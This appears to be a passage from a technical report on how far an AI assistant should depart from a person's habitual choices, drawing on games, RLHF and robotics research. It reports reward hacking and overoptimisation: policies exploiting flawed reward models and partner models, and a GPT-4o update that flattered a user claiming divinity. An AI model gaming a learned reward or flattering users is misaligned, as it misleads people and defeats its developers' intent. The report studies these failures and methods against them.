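| DORA | No human default | 13% ± 3 | 13% ± 1 |

The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games, on a rating that adjusts for opponents' strength and starting positions. BRBot ranked sixth and DORA thirty-second.

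A program can evidently play well among people with a coefficient far below most of those it attributes to them. It is much less clear that the small coefficient is why Diplodocus did well. Among people, Diplodocus-High leads BRBot by 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 6, and Bakhtin and colleagues accept that the tournament alone doesn't show which is better. The lead is clear in a pool of other programs, but five of those eight programs used the same search method as Diplodocus, which may have helped it.

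The bigger problem is that BRBot also put little or no penalty on its own moves. The main difference between the two programs is that BRBot trained against pure imitations of people, while Diplodocus trained against players that sometimes plan more than those imitations do. If Diplodocus is better, the reason is probably its model of people. "High" and "Low" refer to the coefficients used in training, and both versions use the same small coefficient when they play. DORA differs from the others in too many ways for its low score to be much evidence about any single setting.

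A fair test of weaker regularisation would change only the program's own coefficient. Jacob and colleagues' chess experiments come closer to this. When they lowered the search constant below the value that best predicted human moves, the program won more games against Maia but predicted people less well. We would expect this trade-off from the model in a game where the program was given a definition of winning.

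Three expert players also reviewed anonymised games by the four Diplomacy programs. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, though not the same one. One thought Diplodocus-Low made moves that were unexpected and better than a person's. Another called the same version very weak and thought it abandoned its own position for dubious adventures. The experts saw different games, so some of the disagreement may be luck. Even so, people can find it hard to judge a program that departs from human habits, and a person would face the same difficulty with an assistant that regularises less than they do.

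### Cooperating with people in Hanabi

Hanabi is closer to assistance than Diplomacy is, because two partners share one score, whereas in Diplomacy the program plays for itself. Each partner sees the other's cards but not their own, and they use a limited supply of hints to play cards in the right order. A perfect score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes scores zero.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, built a Hanabi program called piKL3 in three stages, each with its own coefficient. They first trained a network to imitate people, using about 235,000 online games, and then improved it with search to model players at different levels of skill. The coefficients for these simulated players were centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10. Next they trained the program to play well with this model, using a coefficient of 0.1 on departures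 from the imitation network. This is the weakening step, with k roughly between 10 and 100. The small coefficient was mainly meant to make the program choose what people tend to do when two actions are almost equally good.

Finally, the program searches during play with a higher coefficient of 2. The default at this stage is the program's own trained policy, so the penalty doesn't keep the program close to people. It lets the search correct serious blunders in unfamiliar positions and otherwise leaves the trained policy alone.

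Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with a program trained, without any penalty, as the best response to the imitation network. In one experiment, 56 people of mixed ability played one game with each program and one with a human expert, without knowing which partner they had. The players averaged 17.18 with piKL3, 16.73 with the unregularised program and 14.54 with the expert. The standard errors are between 1.3 and 1.5, so the two programs are indistinguishable here. The 14 self-described experts did best with a human expert, averaging 23.14, compared to 19.29 with piKL3.

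In the other experiment, experts alternated between the two programs for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 over 111 games with the unregularised program (p = 0.097). They got perfect scores in 31.9 per cent of games with piKL3 and 22.5 per cent with the unregularised program (p = 0.058). Experts did better with piKL3 on both measures, but neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

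Some evidence also suggests that the unregularised program had learned to exploit its model of people. Two copies of the imitation network averaged 19.72 when they played together. The unregularised program averaged 23.19 with that network, about as much as the regularised program scored with a considerably better partner. Hu and colleagues suspect that the unregularised program was overfitting to flaws in the imitation. Its average was about two points lower with real experts than with the imitation network. The regularised program's average was also lower with experts, by about one point, although the final search may account for some of that difference.

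The slope formula describes a similar failure. The unregularised program had the right reward, since Hanabi's scoring rules are known, but its model of how its partner would respond was flawed. It therefore misjudged how well each action would turn out, and it had no penalty to keep it from choosing the actions whose value it overestimated most.

These results give some support to using a small penalty rather than none. They don't show that 0.1 is better than a value between 1 and 10, which would be the comparison with matching the person's coefficient. Hu and colleagues couldn't collect enough games to test the three stages separately, so the better partner model or the final search may account for the whole difference. The reward also came from the rules of the game, as in Diplomacy, whereas an assistant that has inferred its reward from someone's behaviour can be wrong about what they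 want as well as about what will happen.

### Pursuing a learned reward too far

Language-model training offers better evidence on what happens when the reward is an estimate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. The developer usually adds a KL penalty for departing from a reference model. If we treat each complete response as a single action, the reference model is the default policy, the reward model supplies r̂, and the coefficient on the penalty is λ_A.

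In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people and defined its judgements as the true reward, so that they could measure that reward exactly. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, then optimised language models against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the true reward rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. This is overoptimisation, the pattern in the bus example.

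With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward after reinforcement learning closely followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

where α and β are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). They found that α was nearly the same for every size of proxy and that β was smaller for larger ones, so a better reward model lets the developer go further before the true reward falls. Another method, best-of-n sampling, generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. There the formula was d·(α − β·d), which peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 responses, and it went on to predict the results with up to 60,000.

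If a proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, some of the optimisation would be wasted on noise, but the covariance in the slope formula would stay the same as k grew, so the true reward would keep rising. Gao and colleagues concluded from a similar argument that simple noise could not explain the fall after the peak. They attributed most of the fall to the policy producing responses unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers were generally better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

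When Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient, the true reward depended only on how far the model had moved from the start. A larger penalty made training settle earlier, much as if they had stopped it early, but didn't raise the true reward at a given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Although it seems to count against using a KL penalty at all, it fits the model reasonably well, since choosing λ_A amounts to choosing how far along the curve to stop. Lowering the coefficient increases the true reward up to the peak and reduces it after that.

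However, KL distances aren't comparable across methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to get similar results, because some changes to a policy add to the divergence without affecting the reward. A developer who finds a safe distance with one method can't assume the same distance is safe with another.

Direct alignment methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. Their implied reward is the coefficient times the log ratio of the new model to the reference model, the same expression as the inferred reward r̂. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits the results of these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward. The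 formula had half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence, although a curve quadratic in d did about as well as the formula.

### How much further more data lets an assistant go

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain over the default is at most

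σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given request.

Two limits explain the bound. A policy that stays within divergence K of the default can't favour good responses strongly enough to gain more than σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the policy can do no better than choose the best relevant response among those. The paper also shows that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy achieves a gain of the same order. It concludes that the divergence should grow roughly with log(pM), because a smaller divergence wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

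The experiments on the effect of data used a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the source of truth, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. One of the two methods tested weights each response in proportion to exp(r̂/λ), as the assistant's policy does. The highest true reward grew approximately with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99 per cent of the variation under that method, compared with 80 per cent for √M. Because log M fitted the smallest proxy almost equally well, the exact form is less certain than the general finding that returns to data diminish quickly. The pattern held with enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

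This gives a rough rule for the coefficient. If the inferred rewards are normally distributed under the default with standard deviation σ, an assistant with coefficient λ_A diverges from the default by σ²/(2λ_A²). Setting this equal to log M gives λ_A = σ/√(2·log M). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would justify a coefficient just under 30 per cent smaller, if the spread of the inferred rewards stays the same. By this estimate, an assistant that has watched someone for years shouldn't depart very much further from their default than one that has watched them for a few weeks.

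The rule has weak points. The theorem limits how much an assistant can gain, but it doesn't predict that true reward will fall. Its construction uses a proxy equal to the average true reward given the data, and with such a proxy a policy that goes too far stops gaining. In practice, true reward falls because proxies are wrong in ways the theory leaves out. Aouad and colleagues also reweighted a fixed pool of responses rather than training a new policy, and they used a model rather than people as the source of truth.

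### Where developers have dropped the penalty

Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in September 2026, that many developers have removed the KL penalty when training models to reason. His examples include Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1. He describes the penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in training on human preferences, and most implementations there still use it. He warns that published accounts may leave out techniques the developers used, so his lists are probably incomplete.

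These models learn mostly from rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Lambert gives three reasons for removing the penalty: training runs had become longer, the reward was less prone to overoptimisation, and the model could explore more freely. Because the inferred reward is close to the true one, the covariance in the slope formula is close to a variance and stays positive, so a penalty mainly keeps the model from finding better answers.

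Removing the penalty doesn't make these developers' λ_A zero in the sense used here, because the trained model still doesn't always choose the highest-rated action. Training stops after a limited number of steps, and the usual algorithms limit how much each step can change the policy. Gao and colleagues ran almost all their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and they point out that the limit on each step alone made the model drift from its starting point much more slowly.

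Lambert regards overoptimisation as unavoidable with learned rewards, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. One of his examples is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model praised a user who said they felt they were both a god and a prophet. Preference data can encourage this by giving too much weight to supportive answers and too little to accurate ones. Lambert also writes that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance from the reference model. Gao and colleagues found no such benefit, and in their experiments the gap between proxy and true reward was larger with the penalty. Both accept that a policy can move too far in pursuit of a learned reward.

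A reward inferred from someone's behaviour is a learned reward, so the reasoning models' success without a penalty is a poor argument for weakening the penalty in general. The argument is stronger when part of what the person wants is easy to check. If the commuter only cares about reaching work by nine, the assistant can compare arrival times and has little reason to stay near their habits. If they also care about walking through the park, or about a friend they sometimes meet on the train, arrival times measure only part of the reward, and the assistant could make them punctual by sacrificing things they value more.

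## Should the coefficient depend on confidence in the inferred reward?

Uncertainty about what someone wants doesn't by itself justify keeping closer to their default, even if doing so may seem prudent. The example of the train and the bus showed this. Suppose the assistant has a correct posterior, a probability distribution over possible reward functions that properly accounts for everything it has observed. To maximize the person's average reward, it needs only the posterior mean, which gives each action the average of its possible rewards.

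*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves this for sequences of decisions, adapting a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir. A policy's expected reward is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy earns it, so averaging that sum over the possible reward functions gives the same total as calculating it with the average reward function. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same property to show that the best policy for the posterior mean also minimises expected regret, which is the expected shortfall in reward compared with the best policy for the true reward.

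Adding a KL penalty doesn't change the argument, because the penalty doesn't depend on the reward. The argument also applies when the assistant is unsure about the penalty itself. If the assistant thinks the commuter's penalty is equally likely to be a real burden or just the effort of thinking, the expected share of the penalty that remains is one half, and the best ratio k is 2.

A rule that retreats to the default whenever the assistant is unsure can do harm. Suppose the assistant knows that routes B and C are both better than A, but not which of the two is better. The rewards of A, B and C are equally likely to be 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 2 and 1. Following habit gives the commuter an average reward of 0.30. If the assistant instead uses the average rewards of 0, 1.5 and 1.5 with a coefficient of 1, the commuter's average reward rises to 0.79, because the assistant can steer the commuter away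 from the worst route without knowing which route is best.

Any case for caution must rest on other reasons. The assistant may be using raw estimates that it hasn't yet averaged with a prior. It may have to weigh bad outcomes more heavily than good ones, its posterior may be wrong, or it may be able to ask before it acts.

### Averaging as a larger coefficient

Suppose that before observing anything, the assistant expects every action to have the same reward m, with variance τ². It then obtains a raw estimate y(a) for each action, equal to the true reward plus an independent error with variance σ². If both distributions are normal, the posterior mean is

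m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] · (y(a) − m)

Averaging therefore shrinks every estimate towards m by the same factor. The terms in m are the same for every action, so they disappear when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. What remains is a policy proportional to

π̂0(a) · exp( y(a) / [λ_A · (1 + σ²/τ²)] )

An assistant that uses the posterior mean with coefficient λ_A behaves exactly like one that uses the raw estimates with coefficient λ_A·(1 + σ²/τ²). If the errors are as large as the real differences between actions (σ² = τ²), the coefficient doubles. A matching assistant with raw estimates of 0, 1 and 2 would then act as if k were 0.5 and take A on 68 per cent of mornings.

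This makes the confidence rule precise, and the extra caution fades as evidence accumulates. If one month of observation gives estimates with an error variance of 4τ², and errors are independent from month to month, the factor is 5 after one month, 2 after four months, 1.33 after a year and 1.08 after four years.

Many inference methods already include a prior that pulls the rewards together. A developer who uses one of these methods and then raises λ_A because data are scarce counts the same uncertainty twice. In the example with σ² = τ², the assistant would act as if k were 0.25 instead of 0.5.

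The result also depends on λ_A being above zero. If λ_A were zero, the assistant would always take the action with the highest inferred reward, and shrinking all the estimates by the same factor wouldn't change which action that is, however poor the data. If the assistant had expected one kind of journey to be better from the start, averaging would pull it towards that kind of journey rather than towards the commuter's habits.

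### Why one coefficient is too blunt

The errors are rarely the same size for every action. When the assistant infers rewards from how often the commuter takes each route, and already knows the default and the coefficient, the standard error of the reward of a route taken with probability p is roughly

λ̂ · √[(1 − p)/(N·p)]

after N mornings. With a coefficient of 1 and fifty mornings, this is 0.14 for route A and 0.26 for route C. For a route that the commuter takes one morning in fifty, it is about 1. The estimates are therefore worst for the rare actions that weaker regularisation can favour.

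When the estimates have unequal errors, the assistant should shrink each one by its own factor, which can change their order. Suppose the prior mean is 0 and the prior variance is 1. The raw estimate for B is 1 with an error variance of 0.1, and the raw estimate for C is 2 with an error variance of 4. The posterior means are 0.91 for B and 0.40 for C, so B is the better choice. If the assistant uses the raw estimates, changing the single coefficient λ_A alters how strongly it favours C over B, relative to the default, but never makes it favour B.

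A developer could also set a different coefficient for each situation, such as a small one for the usual commute and a large one for travel in an unfamiliar city. This helps if the assistant is equally unsure of every option in the unfamiliar city, but not if it is much more sure of one option than another in the same situation.

### Allowing for a posterior that is wrong

Averaging is enough only if the posterior is right. To allow for error, the assistant can imagine an adversary who changes its beliefs about each action to make that action look worse. The adversary's penalty is b times the KL divergence between the altered beliefs and the original ones, where b is a pessimism parameter. A small b allows larger changes, which makes the assistant more pessimistic.

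For a normal posterior with mean μ and variance σ² (now the variance left over after averaging), lowering the mean by δ has a divergence of δ²/(2σ²). The adversary therefore minimises

μ − δ + b·δ²/(2σ²)

The minimum is at δ = σ²/b, which gives a worst-case reward of

μ − σ²/(2b)

The adversary could also change the shape of the distribution, but for a normal posterior it gains nothing by doing so.

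Suppose two actions have mean rewards of 2 and 1.5, with variances of 2 and 0.2. With b = 1, their worst-case rewards are 1 and 1.4, so the ranking reverses, as it does for any b below 1.8. If both actions are equally likely by default and λ_A is 1, an assistant that uses the means takes the first action 1.65 times as often as the second. If it uses the worst-case rewards, it takes the first 0.67 times as often as the second.

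An assistant with the risk-averse utility −exp(−r/b) arrives at the same formula. Its risk aversion needs a separate justification, because the reward in the model is already the quantity that the person maximises on average. One possible justification is that errors in an inferred reward don't cancel out. A commuter may not mind a risk of delay that varies from day to day, but an assistant that has misunderstood what they like will make the same mistake every morning.

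*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the worst-case formula for language-model training and shows that it connects several existing methods. These methods use an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately on the same task, and treat disagreement between the members as a sign of uncertainty. The worst-case reward is the average of the members' scores when b is very large and the lowest score when b approaches zero. In between, for normally distributed scores, it is the average minus a multiple of the variance.

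Hahami and colleagues note that the pessimism parameter and the policy's KL coefficient have distinct roles and "need not coincide", but set them equal for simplicity. In the notation used here, b = λ_A, and the exponent in the assistant's policy becomes μ/λ_A − σ²/(2λ_A²). The uncertainty term grows faster than the reward term as λ_A falls, so weakening the regularisation also makes the assistant more pessimistic. This is a useful safeguard, because errors matter most when the assistant can move far from the default. But λ_A may be small only because the assistant has taken over the effort of thinking, which is no evidence that the inferred reward is less reliable. Separate parameters let a developer account for thinking effort and reward reliability independently.

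The paper reports no experiments, but it does analyse some practical difficulties. With only five ensemble members, the estimate of the variance has a typical error of about 71 per cent. The normal formula can also be very inaccurate when the members split into groups with very different scores. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten members, eight of which give a suspect response a high score while two give it a low one. If those scores are 2 and −1, for example, their mean is 1.4 and their variance is 1.44. With b = 0.25, the exact worst-case reward is −0.60, but the normal formula gives −1.48, which is lower than any member's score.

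An arbitrary constant in the inferred reward can also make it look more uncertain than it is. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models, points out that training on people's comparisons fixes only the differences between rewards. Two ensemble members can agree on every difference but seem to disagree because one adds 10 to every score. To avoid this, *RewardUQ* adds a training term that keeps each member's rewards centred on zero.

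Since the assistant is meant to stay near a default, a natural solution is to measure every reward relative to the default policy's average reward. The default's relative reward is then zero, with no uncertainty, so pessimism applies only to the gains and losses from leaving it. With absolute rewards, the assistant might penalise the commuter's usual route just because it was unsure how much they enjoy travelling at all.

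### Experiments with pessimistic rewards

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tested whether a KL penalty is still useful once the reward is pessimistic. They first trained an ordinary reward model on people's comparisons of summaries. They then trained it further against a simple opponent that generates 64 responses and picks the one with the highest score. This training lowered the scores of the opponent's choices relative to a reference policy's responses, while requiring the model to still predict people's comparisons well. As a result, a response gets a lower score if it looks good only because the data leave room for error.

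They next trained language models with about 1 billion parameters to summarise online posts, using each version of the reward with and without a KL penalty. They used a larger language model to judge how often each model's summaries were better than summaries written by people.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
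| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward collapsed, while the one trained on the pessimistic reward improved. The latter diverged about twelve times as far as the best policy trained on the ordinary reward, without the collapse that normally follows. Combining the penalty with the pessimistic reward worked worse than using either alone, as one would expect if they partly guard against the same errors.

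The best pessimistic policy won 40.8 per cent of comparisons and the best policy trained with a KL penalty won 40.2 per cent, so the results don't show that pessimism is much better than a well-chosen KL penalty. The advantage was clearer on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the true reward was available. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary training with a KL penalty and 95.0 for the best of the other methods. Xu and colleagues also prove that their method's shortfall relative to any best-of-n policy that the data cover shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true reward.

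Another approach penalises only the actions about which the reward model has no data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, train the reward model to predict the next token in its training responses as well as to score them. If a token has zero probability in a given context under this learned distribution, they call it unsupported and give it the lowest possible long-run value. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values. A neural network gives every token some positive probability, so in practice a developer has to choose a threshold below which a token counts as unsupported.

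To check that this distinction matters, they treated a large reward model's judgements as correct and tested how often a smaller one agreed about which of two responses was better. The smaller model was right 75.9 per cent of the time for responses made entirely of supported tokens, but only 58.1 per cent of the time for those with any unsupported tokens, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In ordinary training, the number of unsupported tokens rose sharply as overoptimisation set in.

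Dai and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters against small reward models of three sizes. Their method reached a higher true reward than the five alternatives, which included a KL penalty and two pessimistic rules that used four reward models. They also tried several KL coefficients. With the KL penalty, overoptimisation began at a distance from the starting model that their method safely exceeded. They argue that this distance is a poor guide to where the reward model is accurate, so a penalty strong enough to keep the policy out of unreliable regions also keeps it out of reliable ones.

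For the commuter, the equivalent rule would be to exclude any kind of journey that doesn't appear in their records and to regularise weakly among the rest. This would guard against strange suggestions, but it would also exclude a new express train that was obviously better. It would still allow the slow bus on route C, because the commuter's records include many trips on it. Dai and colleagues likewise admit that their method assumes the reward model is accurate for the kinds of response it has seen.

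*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also finds that the direction in which a policy moves matters as well as the distance. It argues that a KL penalty limits the distance but discourages all departures alike, and tests a method that suppresses only the updates for which the reward model is unreliable. On a summarisation task, raising the KL coefficient kept the policy closer to its starting point, but the selective method reached the highest true reward.

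In the same paper, a policy trained with a variance penalty from three reward models won about 6 per cent of comparisons, while the selective method won 60 per cent. Using larger reward models in the ensemble didn't help. A gap this wide may partly reflect how well each method suited the task. But Dai and colleagues and Hahami and colleagues both cite earlier evidence that ensemble members can make the same mistakes, and when they do, their agreement gives the assistant false confidence.

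Other results are more favourable to explicit pessimism. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) generates several responses and picks the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. In most of its tests, this picked better responses than using the usual reward estimate, including when both versions had a KL term. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) also subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward and keeps a separate KL penalty, each with its own coefficient.

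### Coefficients that change during training

A developer can instead leave the reward alone and vary the KL coefficient. Several methods do this within direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known direct alignment method. DPO trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Papers on DPO write β for the KL coefficient, which is the opposite of its use as a rationality coefficient.

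Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *β-DPO* that the best coefficient depends on the data. When the two responses in each pair were of similar quality, raising the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the model's win rate from 42 to 33 per cent. When the rejected responses were much worse, a larger coefficient tended to help. They concluded that close pairs are informative and justify larger updates, but that the model may overfit to easy pairs. Their method raises the coefficient in proportion to the gap in implied reward between the two responses.

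Setting the coefficient separately for each pair gave a lower win rate than keeping it fixed, while setting it for each batch of pairs, based on the average gap, gave a higher one. With 40 per cent of the data from easy pairs, the win rate was 16.8 per cent with a coefficient for each pair, 29.2 per cent with a fixed coefficient and 34.9 per cent with one for each batch. With 10 per cent easy pairs, the rates were 49.2, 50.2 and 57.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower rates to outliers, which gave some pairs extreme coefficients that distorted the training. An assistant that adjusted its coefficient after every surprising choice the commuter made would run a similar risk.

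Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) did get a separate coefficient for each pair to work in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. They use the mixture result of Liu and colleagues to estimate how the model would rate both responses if it had trained with a slightly larger or smaller coefficient. If either change would separate the preferred response from the rejected one more clearly, they make that change for that pair. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way had a length-corrected win rate of 46.4 per cent on a standard chatbot test, compared with 40.3 for ordinary DPO and 43.4 for β-DPO.

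Lee and colleagues found that their method raises the coefficient for confusing pairs, which have a small gap in implied reward, while β-DPO lowers it. Both methods improve on a fixed coefficient, so they can't both support a simple rule that links confidence to caution.

Wu and colleagues describe a large coefficient as cautious, while *SP²DPO* (2026), a method that sets the coefficient for each pair in advance, describes it as enforcing stronger updates. They probably differ because the coefficient has two effects in DPO. Write h for the gap between the log ratios of the two responses. The strength of each training update is proportional to β·[1 − s(β·h)], where s is the logistic function, which equals one half at zero. At the start h is 0 and the strength is β/2, so a larger coefficient makes the first updates stronger. The updates fade once h reaches a few multiples of 1/β, so a larger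 coefficient also makes the model stop nearer to its starting point. For an assistant that acts on a finished estimate of reward, a larger coefficient only means staying closer to the default.

Later methods vary the coefficient in other ways. *Se-DPO* (2026) uses a different coefficient for each token position, so the model can depart from the reference freely at some points in a response and hardly at all at others. *MixDPO* (2026) treats the coefficient as varying across a population, because some people's preferences are stronger than others'. Strength of preference is different from confidence, since an assistant can be quite certain that someone's preference is weak.

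*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) comes closer to a confidence rule. It limits the gap in implied reward according to how uncertain the reference model is about the next token, so training can't make an uncertain model very confident. In ordinary DPO, lowering the coefficient from 0.20 to 0.05 raised the number of confident false answers from 1,595 to 1,701, and the model's stated confidence became a slightly worse guide to its accuracy. With the limit, the number stayed between 1,591 and 1,599 at all three coefficients tested. The improvement is small, but it shows that limiting confidence directly can make the choice of coefficient matter less.

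### Sharing control of a robot

Robotics has a longer record of varying how closely a machine follows a person. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm, perhaps with a joystick, while the robot tries to infer what they are reaching for and helps. Dragan and Srinivasa proposed blending the two commands:

command = α · robot's command + (1 − α) · person's command

where α rises with the robot's confidence in the person's goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) gives the measure of confidence they used in experiments, max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the nearest target and D is a threshold. With a threshold of 40 centimetres, the robot has no influence until the hand is within 40 centimetres of an object, and at 10 centimetres it supplies three quarters of the command.

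This blend is a special case of the formula in k. If the person's command and the robot's command are the centres of two normal distributions with the same spread, then raising the robot's distribution to the power α and the person's to the power 1 − α, and multiplying them, gives a normal distribution centred on the blended command. So α takes the place of k, and doubling it halves the KL coefficient. Unlike a commuter's habits, the default here is the person's current joystick input, so they can change it as soon as they disagree with the robot.

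Later systems measure confidence in different ways. *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control* (2020) multiplies the robot's confidence that it has identified the person's goal by its confidence that it can reach that goal. If the two are 0.8 and 0.5, the robot gets 40 per cent of the control. An assistant that books journeys could use the same method, since it may know which train the commuter wants but be unsure whether it can get them a seat. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) measures how well the most likely goal explains the person's movements, and returns control to the person when the fit is poor.

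Some designers also limit the robot's share of control for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps α at 0.8, citing evidence that people prefer to keep some control. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) observes that confidence-based rules don't account for how much help the person wants, and lets users set α themselves at any point during the task. If people value control for its own sake, part of the penalty for departing from their default reflects a real loss to them, however sure the assistant is of their goal.

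The posterior-mean objection applies to robots too. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) considers a robot helping a person who is equally likely to want either of two objects. A common measure of confidence, the difference between the two probabilities, is then zero, so a blending rule that uses it gives no help. But if both objects are in front of the robot's hand, moving forward helps with either. The paper has the robot choose the action with the lowest expected cost over the possible goals, which lets it start helping before it knows which object the person wants.

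### Learning more before acting

Uncertainty can also be a reason to move further from the default, because the assistant can learn about an option by trying it. In Thompson sampling, the assistant draws one reward function from its posterior and acts as if it were true, here with the usual KL penalty. *POETS* (2026) approximates this by training several versions of a language model and picking one at random for each action.

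Suppose the commuter's assistant thinks route C is equally likely to have the fast train, worth 2, or the slow bus, worth 0. With a coefficient of 1, it takes C on 10 per cent of mornings if it uses the posterior mean and on 14 per cent if it uses Thompson sampling. Each trip on C can reveal which service is running.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that spreads a policy's actions across the plausible reward functions in proportion to their weights. In tests on mathematics problems with an ensemble of noisy judges, the method was more robust to noise than ordinary training or pessimistic ensemble methods. This counts against treating a retreat to default behaviour as the only sensible response to uncertainty. For a single decision with a correct posterior, however, spreading actions can't achieve a higher expected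 reward than choosing the best action for the posterior mean. An assistant that experiments on a real commuter also exposes them to the consequences of its mistakes.

The assistant can often do better by asking. If C is worth either 2 or 0, with equal probability, and B is worth 1, the assistant can earn at most 1 on average without asking. If it asks which service is running, it can take C when the train is running and B when the bus is, for an average of 1.5. The answer is therefore worth 0.5 every morning until the timetable changes. A matching assistant would gain only 0.12, because it would often take A whatever the answer was. If B were worth 2.5, the answer would be worth nothing to an assistant free to take the best route, because it would choose B either way.

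Being able to ask the commuter justifies extra caution mainly when an action is hard to undo. A single trip on the slow bus gives them one bad morning and answers the question. An annual ticket for route C could commit them to a year of bad mornings, so the assistant should keep buying day tickets for their usual routes until they answer.

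## What happens when the model of the person is wrong?

An assistant that has the right model of a person but too little evidence can wait for more, or ask. More data does not fix misspecification, which is a mismatch between the assumed model and the process that produced the behaviour. The assistant may have the wrong value for the person's coefficient, or may assume a single value when the real one changes with the situation. The person may also be biased in a consistent direction, or still be finding out what they like. These mismatches can occur even when the assistant knows the person's default policy, which the examples below assume it does.

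### A wrong value for the coefficient

If the assistant fits the reward and the coefficient together, a wrong λ̂ does no harm in the task where it observed the person. The formula in k showed that this holds whether the assistant matches λ̂ or weakens it, provided that it sets λ_A as a multiple of λ̂.

The error starts to matter when something other than behaviour fixes the scale of the reward. Suppose the assistant knows that the commuter's three routes are worth 0, 1 and 2 but not which is which. If it assumes the correct coefficient of 1, the true order, in which A is the worst route, fits the commuter's behaviour best. If it assumes 0.25, it expects them to take the best route almost every morning, and it can't reconcile the true order with their taking A half the time. The order that fits best is then the one that gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and 2. After ten typical mornings, the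 evidence favours this order over the true one by about 2,900 to one, and the odds grow with further mornings. If C then closes, a matching assistant takes A on more than 99 per cent of mornings, while the commuter would take the better route, B, on a third of them, and weakening makes this worse.

An error in the other direction is easier to correct. If the assistant assumes a coefficient of 4, the true order still fits best, although the assistant needs between eight and nine times as many mornings to become equally sure. A matching assistant would stay too close to the default, earning 0.33 on average against the commuter's 0.73. It could recover the loss by using a smaller λ_A because it has the order right, whereas no choice of λ_A corrects the order in the first case.

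*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found the same asymmetry in simulations. The paper uses the rationality coefficient β, so overestimating β corresponds to underestimating λ. The simulated people moved around a grid of coloured squares, where each colour had its own reward, and gave feedback by demonstrating a path, comparing two paths, or stopping a robot partway along its path. All the reward functions had the same overall size, so rescaling the reward could not compensate for a wrong β.

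To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues gave each simulated person four known reward functions and collected five pieces of feedback on each. They then used the estimate to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces. The results were about as good as with the true β. For people noisier than a β of 1 implies, they were also much better than with the common assumption that β is 1. For less noisy people, that assumption made the results only slightly worse.

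The reasoning rests on three short proofs. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among those that best explain their choices whatever β the assistant assumes, so a low value does no harm in that case. As the assumed β rises, the assistant concentrates its belief on fewer reward functions. If the person does make a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β·g), where g is the reward they lost by making it. A high β therefore makes the assistant treat an ordinary mistake as strong evidence against the true reward.

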